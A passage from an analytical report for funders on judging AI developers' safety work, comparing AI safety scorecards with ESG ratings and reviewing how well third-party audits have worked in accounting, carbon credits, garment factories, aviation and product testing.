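Contribution is harder to measure. Suppose 1,000 would-be fraudsters try the model in a year and the filter stops 900 of them. If half of them then get help from another company's model, the filter has prevented 450 frauds. But the developer would have needed a filter anyway to satisfy its business customers. If a basic one would have stopped 600 fraudsters, and half of those had gone elsewhere too, it would have prevented 300 frauds. The safety team's contribution is the difference of 150 frauds, a sixth of the 900 attempts the filter stopped.

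The developer could estimate the 600 by running a basic filter on the same requests. It can't see how many fraudsters went elsewhere, because their requests went to other companies' systems. Comparing the developer with its rivals, as USAID's guidance would suggest, might show that its model resists misuse better than theirs, but not how much of the difference came from the safety team.

The foundation also has to work out its own contribution. If the developer would have paid for the team from its own revenue, the grant prevented no fraud and in effect paid for something else.

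The last dimension is risk, including the risk that the safety work backfires. A developer might release a more capable model because its filter looks convincing, and criminals might then find a way round the filter. Impact investors have little practice with this kind of question. Leijonhufvud and colleagues found that only 24% of them had a standard way to assess negative impacts.

For catastrophes, even the rough arithmetic above is impossible, because there is no series of outcomes to count. Suppose that without the safety team, misuse of the developer's models would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that the team cuts this to 0.5%. That would be a huge achievement, but it would be very hard to detect. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 90.4% without the team and 95.1% with it. A funder who began with even odds that the team worked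 would be only 51% confident after ten years without a catastrophe. Reaching 95% confidence would take nearly 600 such years, and developers replace their models far more often than that.

A funder could count near misses instead of catastrophes, since they are more common, but the count depends on how hard the developer looks. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one incident, and a developer that never searched would have reported none.

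### Safety scores that track general ability

Developers often use benchmarks, standard tests that score each model, as a substitute for outcomes. If a model's score on a safety benchmark goes up, the developer may present that as the safety team's achievement.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested that inference in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of each of a range of language models on general tests, such as mathematics and reasoning, into a single capability score. Then they checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

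Scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with models' general capability. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could have trained a larger model, done no safety work, and reported progress on truthfulness. Other benchmarks, including tests of whether users can trick a model into breaking its rules, had a much weaker link to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models generally looked more dangerous.

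A better score on a benchmark that tracks capability is poor evidence of a safety team's contribution, because the improvement would have come without the team. The improvement can still be real, since a more capable model may well repeat fewer falsehoods. The models in the study are now old and the exact correlations may have changed, but the check is easy to repeat on new models.

In later, broader work, Salaudeen and colleagues list five things to check when deciding what claims a test score can support. Some apply directly to a funder reading a safety score, including whether the test covers all the relevant cases, whether it measures the intended quality or something else like skill at taking tests, and whether the results hold outside the test's own conditions. They applied the list mainly to claims about ability, though they say it also works for claims about risk. They want developers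 to state which claims each test is meant to support before deploying a model in a critical field such as healthcare.

A funder could separate the effect of safety work from that of general ability by asking for the same model's scores before and after the safety team worked on it. The two versions would have roughly equal capability. Usually only the developer has both, so the funder would depend on the developer to run the comparison or let someone else do it.

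### Are process measures good enough?

If nobody can observe the outcome, a funder can still check whether the developer does things that ought to reduce risk. Impact funds already largely work this way. Geczy and colleagues found that the most common specific duties were to consider impact when choosing investments and to measure it afterwards. These duties concern the fund's process, so an investor can check whether the fund has met them without estimating any counterfactual.

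An AI developer has similar records. A funder could ask whether the safety team sees each model before release, how long the developer takes to fix a reported way to bypass its filters, and how often a test result has delayed a launch. The answers would expose a developer whose safety team has little influence, which is very useful to a funder who would otherwise have only the developer's word.

A process measure is only as good as the reasons for thinking that the process works. Testers can check a misuse filter by attacking the model with the filter on and off and comparing the results, but the case for a committee that reviews plans for responding to a catastrophe rests mostly on argument. A developer can also satisfy the measure by holding the meetings and filing the reports without reducing the risk.

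Results are harder for a developer to inflate when they are outside its control. For instance, a funder could pay an outside group to attempt misuse at times the developer doesn't know about, and then ask the developer what its monitors had caught. This wouldn't show how likely real misuse is, and it would cover only the kinds of attack that the group thought to try. But the developer couldn't inflate its success rate as Gavi's governments inflated theirs, because the outside group would know how many attempts it had made.

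## What does disagreement among ESG raters imply for scores of AI developers?

Few funders can commission their own tests, so many will rely on the safety scores that several groups now publish for AI developers. Investors have used similar scores for companies' ESG conduct since the 1980s, and researchers have checked how often raters agree about the same company.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the 2014 ratings of 924 companies by six widely used raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99.

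A company in Sustainalytics' top 10% could be below average according to another rater. Agreement was weakest on governance, where the average correlation between raters was 0.30. Raters disagreed even about public facts. The correlation was 0.59 on whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board. On lobbying, companies that Sustainalytics scored well tended to score badly with Moody's.

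### Why do the raters disagree?

Berg and colleagues identify three sources of disagreement. Raters differ in scope when one counts something, such as lobbying, that another ignores. They differ in measurement when they score the same thing in different ways, for example when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. They differ in weights when they disagree about how much each item matters.

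Suppose two raters score the same AI developer out of 100.

| Category | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | 80 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Security | 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.3 |
| Governance | Not scored | None | 30 | 0.3 |
| Total | 70 | | 47 | |

Starting from A's total and changing one thing at a time shows where the 23-point gap comes from. Replacing A's score for testing with B's lowers the total from 70 to 55, so measurement accounts for 15 points. Weighting testing and security 4 to 3, as B does, instead of equally lowers the total to 54.3, so weights account for about 0.7 points. Adding B's governance score lowers the total to 47, so scope accounts for the remaining 7.3 points.

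The answer depends on the order of the changes. If the weights change first, the total rises by 1.4 points, and measurement then accounts for 17.1. Berg and colleagues instead sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated the weight each rater gave to each category. For each pair of raters, they then fitted one common set of weights to the categories both covered. They attributed any gap that remained under the common weights to measurement, the gap from categories that only one rater covered to scope, and the rest to weights. They then calculated how much each part contributed to the variation in the gap across all 924 companies.

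On average, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weights 6%. Under an alternative statistical method, scope contributed as much as measurement, so the split between those two is uncertain. Weights mattered little under both methods, so investors who reweight a rating to suit their own priorities are adjusting the part that causes the least disagreement.

KLD and MSCI were an exception. Measurement contributed only 17% of their disagreement, probably because MSCI had bought KLD and the two ratings used similar data.

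Some of the disagreement about measurement came from what Berg and colleagues call the rater effect. A company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with the same rater in others. After accounting for the company and the category, the rater's general view of the company explained another 15% of the variation in category scores. This may be because analysts specialise in companies instead of topics, so a good impression in one area affects their judgement in the next. An AI developer with a reputation for caution could benefit in the same way.

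### More disclosure can mean more disagreement

*Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that raters generally disagreed more about companies that disclosed more about their ESG conduct. A plausible explanation is that raters have little to interpret when a company publishes almost nothing, and many treat the lack of disclosure as a bad sign. A long report gives them more to interpret differently. If so, when raters agree that a secretive company deserves a low score, their agreement may show only that they know little about it.

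Raters can also change past scores. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) found that Refinitiv had made widespread changes to ratings it had already issued. Companies with better scores had higher stock returns in the rewritten data, but not in the original. An investor who tested the ratings on the rewritten data would have overestimated how useful they had been at the time. Funders who want to track a developer's score over several years should keep their own dated copies.

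In July 2026 the EU began to apply a regulation that requires ESG raters serving its market to be authorised, disclose their methods and manage conflicts of interest. It doesn't prescribe how they measure, so raters can comply and still disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings, because that would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. They also think the existing ratings contain useful information despite the noise.

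### Who scores AI developers, and on what?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest scorecard for AI developers, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, governance and plans for controlling much more capable AI. The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the areas they know about, weighting each indicator as they see fit. The overall score is an average on the American grade scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

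Some of the index's indicators reflect opinions about what a responsible company should do. For example, the institute records whether each company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. It also records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A funder may reasonably disagree about how strongly either indicates safety.

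SaferAI, another non-profit, scores only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to the frameworks of 12 companies. A firm commitment earns more than a phrase like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The paper discloses this, but a funder should still discount G42's score somewhat.

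AI Lab Watch (2025), the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, scored seven companies on what they were doing about extreme risks. Risk assessment made up 27% of the score, and preventing models from scheming against their developers made up 21%. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) said he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores are now badly out of date.

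*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Much of what it covers, such as where companies get their training data and how much energy they use, has little to do with catastrophic risk. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. IBM's score is good evidence that it is open about its models, but not that they are safer than other companies' models.

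| Scorecard | Date of scores | Companies | What earns points | Main evidence | Who scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | 9 | Safety practices, policies and public positions | Public documents and a company survey | Seven outside experts |
| SaferAI | December 2025 | 12 | Commitments in safety frameworks | The frameworks alone | SaferAI researchers |
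| AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | 7 | Actions against extreme risks | Public information | One researcher |
| Stanford | December 2025 | 13 | Disclosure | Public information and companies' own reports | Academic researchers |

SaferAI's 2025 paper assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework, so the 34% score doesn't reflect the February 2026 version, which dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

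A newer ranking relies on tests of the models themselves. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get each one to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A developer can't improve its place in that ranking by writing a better policy. However, the test covers only safeguards against misuse in models that outsiders can reach.

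### Do the scorecards agree?

All four of the document-based scorecards cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. This is how they rank those five.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Stanford |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Google | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It equals 1 − 6S/[n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of companies and S is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. SaferAI's and Stanford's rankings differ by one place on OpenAI, two on Google and one on Meta, so S is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. With n = 5, the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

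The six pairs of scorecards have rank correlations between 0.7 and 1, with an average of 0.85. This average isn't comparable to the 0.54 for ESG raters, because Berg and colleagues had 924 companies and correlated the scores themselves instead of the ranks. With only five companies, two random rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

The correlations also depend heavily on which companies are included. Adding Amazon, the only other company that both SaferAI and Stanford scored, lowers the correlation between their scores from 0.7 to about 0.5. The Future of Life Institute and Stanford have eight companies in common, and their scores for those companies have a correlation of 0.79. They disagree most over DeepSeek, which ranks fourth of the eight in Stanford's index and seventh in the institute's. DeepSeek discloses more than several of its rivals but has published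 no safety framework.

Most of the scorecards rank Anthropic first and xAI near the bottom. A funder choosing between OpenAI and Google would find that two scorecards rank OpenAI higher and two rank Google higher.

Raters can also rank companies similarly but disagree about how far apart they are. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and AI Lab Watch ranked the six companies they both covered in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.89. But Meta's score was 40% of Anthropic's in the institute's index and 19% in AI Lab Watch. A funder using the institute's index might see Meta as a weaker candidate, while one using AI Lab Watch might rule it out.

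The four scorecards also share sources, so their agreement is not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's records for part of its section on research. All four also rely heavily on what the companies publish about themselves.

### Same frameworks, different grades

The institute uses SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks, so its grades and SaferAI's ratings have nearly the same scope, which is rare. The institute's own panel does the scoring, so any differences between the two should come mostly from measurement and weights.

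In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for their safety frameworks and Meta a D+. The same month, Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%. They explain that Meta's framework describes specific ways in which its models could cause a catastrophe, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Index's panel apparently cared less about this difference or saw other strengths in Google DeepMind's framework. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that AI scorecards have the same measurement problem as ESG ratings, even when the raters share evidence.

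It is hard to tell whether scores of AI developers also have a rater effect. Anthropic had the best or joint-best grade in all six areas of the institute's 2026 index. It may be better in every area, or reviewers who admired its research may have graded its governance generously. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right. SaferAI published the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 of its scores, so a funder can look up the basis for any score it doubts.

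### When a score changes

A change in a developer's grade may have little to do with its conduct. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C between the institute's December 2025 and July 2026 editions, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but the companies in fourth to eighth place in the earlier edition were within 0.19 points of each other, so a small change could move a company several places. The institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer between the two editions.

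The average score on Stanford's transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because companies disclosed less and partly because the scoring changed. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had also changed the indicators and set a higher bar for several of them. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Stricter criteria probably don't fully explain such large drops, since some other companies lost only a few points.

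A grade can improve when a developer withdraws a promise. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− in the institute's next edition. The institute criticised the withdrawal in its report, recommended that Anthropic reverse it, and quoted reviewers who thought such retreats had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It also praised Anthropic's detailed framework and its commitment to outside audits, which may explain the higher grade. But a funder who had backed Anthropic because of the pause commitment could not have learned from the grade that Anthropic had dropped it.

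### What a funder can take from these scores

Scores based on public documents are good at showing what a developer hasn't published. The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no full safety framework. A funder can confirm that in an afternoon and ask the company why.

Scores can also show what a funder could reasonably ask for, because a developer will find it hard to claim that a commitment is impractical if a competitor has already made it. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted every best practice found in the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. The biggest gap was in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

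These scores can't show whether a developer keeps its promises, and a company can earn more points for a detailed promise it ignores than for good work it never describes. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. SaferAI likewise takes the frameworks at face value. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests.

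A low score may therefore mean that a developer is careless, or that it is careful but discloses little. This is a particular problem for security. Companies rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting their models from theft, sometimes for good reason, so the institute can't assess it.

Averaging several scorecards reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If four raters make independent mistakes of similar size, averaging their scores roughly halves the typical error. If all four overrate a developer by 10 points because they believed the same false statement, the average is still 10 points too high. *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, 2022) presents a better way to handle noise in ESG ratings, which uses other raters' scores to correct each rating statistically. The correction typically doubled the estimated link between ratings and stock returns.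 But the method needs many companies and raters whose errors are largely unrelated, and AI scorecards meet neither condition.

Funders should be especially wary of tying a grant to a total score. Berg and colleagues warn that executives whose pay depends on an ESG rating may improve the rating without improving the company's conduct. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so an AI developer might raise its score with little effort by assigning someone to write one. The report would be worthwhile if the funder wanted more disclosure, but it wouldn't make the developer's models safer.

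A funder would do better to pick the few scorecard entries relevant to the claim it is paying for and read the evidence behind them. If a grant depends on a developer's promise to let outsiders test its models before release, the funder can look up the scorecards' findings on outside testing, then ask the developer for the testers' names and contact them.

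## How often has third-party verification worked in other sectors?

Scorecards depend on what AI developers choose to publish, but auditors can ask for unpublished records. An audit may therefore be much more useful to a funder. How much more depends on how often auditors detect false claims, which few industries have measured.

| Sector | What the checker examines | Measured rate | How researchers got it | Main weakness |
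| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company accounts | Whether the accounts are honest | About one fraud in three comes to light; auditors exposed 10% of known frauds | Compared a collapsed audit firm's clients with other companies; read news reports on 216 cases | Covers alleged frauds, and assumes that intense scrutiny exposes all of them |
| Audits of those accounts | Whether the auditor had enough evidence | 8% of inspected audits deficient at the four largest US firms in 2025, about a third at the next two | A regulator re-examined 312 audits | Mostly risky audits; a deficient audit can still reach the right answer |
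| Carbon credits | Tonnes of emissions avoided | About 16% of credits match real reductions | Compared projects with control groups or past data | Covers a fifth of credits, and tests the rules as well as the auditors |
| Garment factories | Working conditions and safety | None | Disasters at audited factories | Nobody counted the dangerous factories that auditors caught |
| Aircraft design | Whether a design meets safety rules | None | Investigations of two crashes | One aircraft model, chosen because it crashed |
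| Consumer products | Whether a sample meets a standard | None | Inferred from wide use | Wide use shows demand, not accuracy |
| Start-ups | What founders tell investors | None | Court records of two frauds | Investors seldom publicise the frauds they avoided |

The three measured rates describe different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to pay an outside firm to audit their accounts every year. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out how often auditors expose fraud. They searched about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each fraud.

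Auditors exposed 10% of the frauds, fewer than employees (17%), journalists (13%) or industry-specific regulators (13%). The SEC exposed 7% and shareholders 3%.

The 10% figure understates what auditors achieve. When an auditor makes a company correct fraudulent accounts before publication, that fraud never appears in the data. Many of the cases also had little to do with accounting. In one, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not telling them that illegal price-fixing had raised its revenue.

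Auditors also had little to gain from speaking up. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who exposed a client's fraud were more likely to lose that client than those who didn't, and found no significant evidence that they won more business elsewhere. Of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their jobs. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward, though. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

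After new standards in 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, the share of frauds they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. That is encouraging, but the standards may not explain all of the increase, because the Enron scandal had just frightened the whole profession.

Those 216 cases leave out frauds that nobody noticed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many there were, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large listed US companies used Andersen in 2001. After the collapse, they all needed new auditors, and journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) looked for other frauds among them.

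The estimate compares how much pre-collapse fraud later came to light at former Andersen clients and at other companies. Suppose it came to light at 3% of former Andersen clients but only 1% of other companies. If both groups had committed fraud at the same rate, and the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients exposed all of theirs, then ordinary scrutiny finds one fraud in three.

The actual result was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The first assumption held up fairly well, because Andersen's clients had looked no more fraudulent than other companies on any of eight measures. The second is probably too generous, because some frauds must have gone undetected even under that scrutiny, which would make the true detection rate lower. All the cases are alleged frauds, since companies settle before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive.

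Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If a third of those frauds are eventually detected, about 97 of every 100 companies have clean records, and nearly 7 of those 97 are fraudulent. A clean record therefore lowers the chance of fraud only from 10% to about 7%. The equivalent percentages for AI developers are unknown, but a clean record is weak evidence whenever checkers miss most of the problems they look for.

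### Enron and Wirecard

Both companies each had a leading audit firm. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen was therefore partly auditing work it had helped to design, and it risked losing both fees if it objected. The Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* published the reporting that first exposed Enron.

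EY audited the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts in the Philippines probably didn't exist. The *Financial Times* had been questioning its accounts for years, and the German financial regulator had responded by filing a criminal complaint against the paper's journalists. The newspaper later reported that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money Wirecard claimed to have there, and had relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee.

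A funder could easily repeat EY's reported mistake. A developer might forward a letter from an outside tester, and the funder might file it without contacting the tester.

### What inspectors find in auditors' files

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Its inspectors choose some completed audits and check whether the audit firm had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. If it didn't, they record a deficiency, even though the accounts may still be correct.

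The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports a deficiency rate of 39% across all inspected firms, down from 46% the year before. The biggest firms do better. Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) reports that the rate at Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. The rate was higher still for audits of brokerage firms, at 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

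The rates could overstate or understate how often audits in general are deficient. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, which pushes the rates up. But the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures* explains that inspections are not designed to find every deficiency in the audits they cover. Few deficiencies led to corrected accounts. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, counted one restatement tied to the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms.

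The sudden improvement has raised doubts about the inspectors. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that if earlier trends had continued, the four firms' combined rate would have been 14% to 17% instead of 8%. Over the same period, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post suggests that the board may have removed findings after firms objected, but calls this speculation because the process is confidential.

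Either explanation fits the published numbers. AI auditing could have the same problem if a government or industry body starts inspecting the auditors, since a falling failure rate might mean better audits or a weaker inspector.

### Carbon credits that auditors approved

A carbon credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that a project kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Project operators calculate their own totals under the rules of a crediting programme. An outside auditor checks the calculation, and the programme then issues credits for sale.

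Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, collected 14 studies covering 2,346 projects and compared the credits each project received with the reductions it probably achieved. They define the achievement ratio as

A × (B − P − L) / C.

C is the number of credits issued. B is the emissions that would have happened without the project, P is the project's own emissions, and L is leakage, meaning emissions the project moved elsewhere. A measures additionality on a scale from 0 to 1, so a wind farm whose owners would have built it anyway scores 0, however much clean electricity it generates.

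B, the counterfactual, causes most of the problems. Suppose a forest project claims that loggers would have cleared 1,000 hectares without it. Loggers clear 100, so the project receives credits for saving 900. If comparable unprotected land nearby loses only 300 hectares, the project really saved 200. If the project also led loggers to clear another 50 hectares next door, it saved a net 150, and the ratio of real to credited savings is 150/900, or about 17%.

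| Project type | Share of credits matching real reductions |
| --- | --- |
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction |
| Improved forest management in the US | No significant reduction |

Probst and colleagues estimate that 812 million of 972 million credits probably didn't represent real reductions. Those 972 million are about a fifth of all the credits that the main programmes have issued, and the rest could be better or worse. The estimates are also rough. Two research groups examined the same 26 forest projects and got average ratios of 10.5% and 18.5%, and their results for individual projects had a correlation of only 0.4. But both groups found that most of the credits were unjustified.

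Later studies also found that forest carbon credits greatly overstated the savings. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, and Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets* reports that 19% met their stated targets. University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* describes a study that found almost eleven times as many forest credits as the savings justified, although many of the projects had meaningfully slowed forest loss.

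It isn't clear how much of this is the auditors' fault. Some operators chose favourable data, and the auditors accepted it. In other cases the rules were poor, and an auditor could apply them perfectly and still approve worthless credits. For example, American forest owners could earn credits by comparing their land with the regional average, so owners who already cut few trees joined the programme and got paid without changing anything.

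Cynthia Giles and Cary Coglianese put more of the blame on the auditors. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that they looked at 95 projects with inflated carbon credits and found that 21 of the 33 auditors approved by Verra, the largest voluntary programme, had worked on them. Giles told Mongabay (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025) that this was evidence of a structural problem and that no auditor could be truly independent.

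Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that the researchers picked the 95 projects, out of 2,485 registered, because they already knew those had overstated their credits. Verra also says that four auditors were responsible for most of the problematic project approvals, and that it suspended four auditors over rice-growing projects.

Verra has a point about the 21 auditors. If 95 failures were spread randomly among 2,485 projects, and each of 33 auditors handled about 75 projects, any one auditor would have about a 95% chance of at least one failure, so even a good auditor would probably appear on the list. But the 95 were only the failures someone had already found, and the results Probst and colleagues collected suggest there were many more. ICVCM (2026), a body that sets quality standards for carbon credits, reported in July that problems with auditors' performance and oversight persisted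 across the market.

### Certified factories

In August 2012, the Italian certification company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. RINA had relied on an inspection by a local subcontractor. About three weeks later, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, but the arson doesn't explain why so many people couldn't get out.

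In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors working under a business association's code of conduct had visited at least two of the garment factories inside. The association said its audits covered working conditions and did not assess whether the building was structurally sound. Cracks had appeared the day before, and a bank and shops on the lower floors had closed, but managers ordered the garment workers back in.

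Inspectors checked fire safety at the Ali Enterprises factory and still certified it. At Rana Plaza, the audit did not cover the structural defect that caused the fatal collapse. Funders should check the scope of an AI developer's audit as carefully as its verdict, because the auditor might have thoroughly examined the public model but not a more capable one that the developer uses internally.

After the Rana Plaza factory collapse, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Engineers working for the Accord inspected about 1,600 factories, found tens of thousands of hazards and published their reports. The brands had a legal duty to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs, and the factories fixed most of the hazards. Without a comparison group, it's hard to say how many lives this saved. But the engineers were checking physical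 things like exits and load-bearing columns, and could return to see whether the factories had made the repairs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on the agency's behalf. They know the aircraft far better than outsiders do, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

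Brundage and colleagues describe Boeing as having certified 96% of the MAX's parts itself. But the *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the FAA was letting Boeing certify 96% of its own work by 2018, a year after the agency had approved the MAX. Under either reading, the figure measures how much the FAA delegated. It doesn't show how often the delegates were wrong, or account for the fact that one safety-critical system matters more than thousands of routine parts.

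An internal Boeing survey is more informative about the incentives. Of the employees who acted for the FAA, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% feared consequences for reporting concerns. The survey measured perceptions, and employees with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but Boeing had the results before the crashes.

After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

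The MAX is not typical of aviation, since commercial flying in rich countries is extremely safe and the FAA has delegated work to manufacturers for decades. Delegation seems to work better when there are other checks, and aviation has mandatory accident reporting, flight tests and public investigators. An AI developer whose staff approve its own models is subject to fewer such checks.

### Do product-testing laboratories do better?

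UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, tests products such as appliances and cables against published safety standards. Brundage and colleagues report that its mark goes on 22 billion products a year, and they present product testing as one of the more successful models for AI to follow. One of their many co-authors works at UL Solutions, which does the testing.

There are good reasons to expect laboratories to do well. A tester can put a heater on a bench and measure how hot it gets, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. UL also sends inspectors to factories unannounced to check that the products still match the sample it approved. Retailers and insurers often insist on certification, so a manufacturer that fails certification loses sales. If a dangerous product gets through, customers complain and regulators can order a recall, so the laboratory can learn from its mistake.

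There is little evidence that laboratories do better. The 22 billion marks reflect manufacturers' demand for certification and don't measure its accuracy. House fires and electrocutions have become rarer over the past century, but building codes, better materials and smoke alarms also helped. A fair estimate would compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, which is difficult because manufacturers who skip certification are probably more careless to begin with.

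Product certification has also failed badly. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved the quality system of the French breast-implant maker PIP for more than a decade. It reviewed documents and announced its visits. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone that regulators had never approved for medical use. Testing a few implants bought from a hospital might well have caught it.

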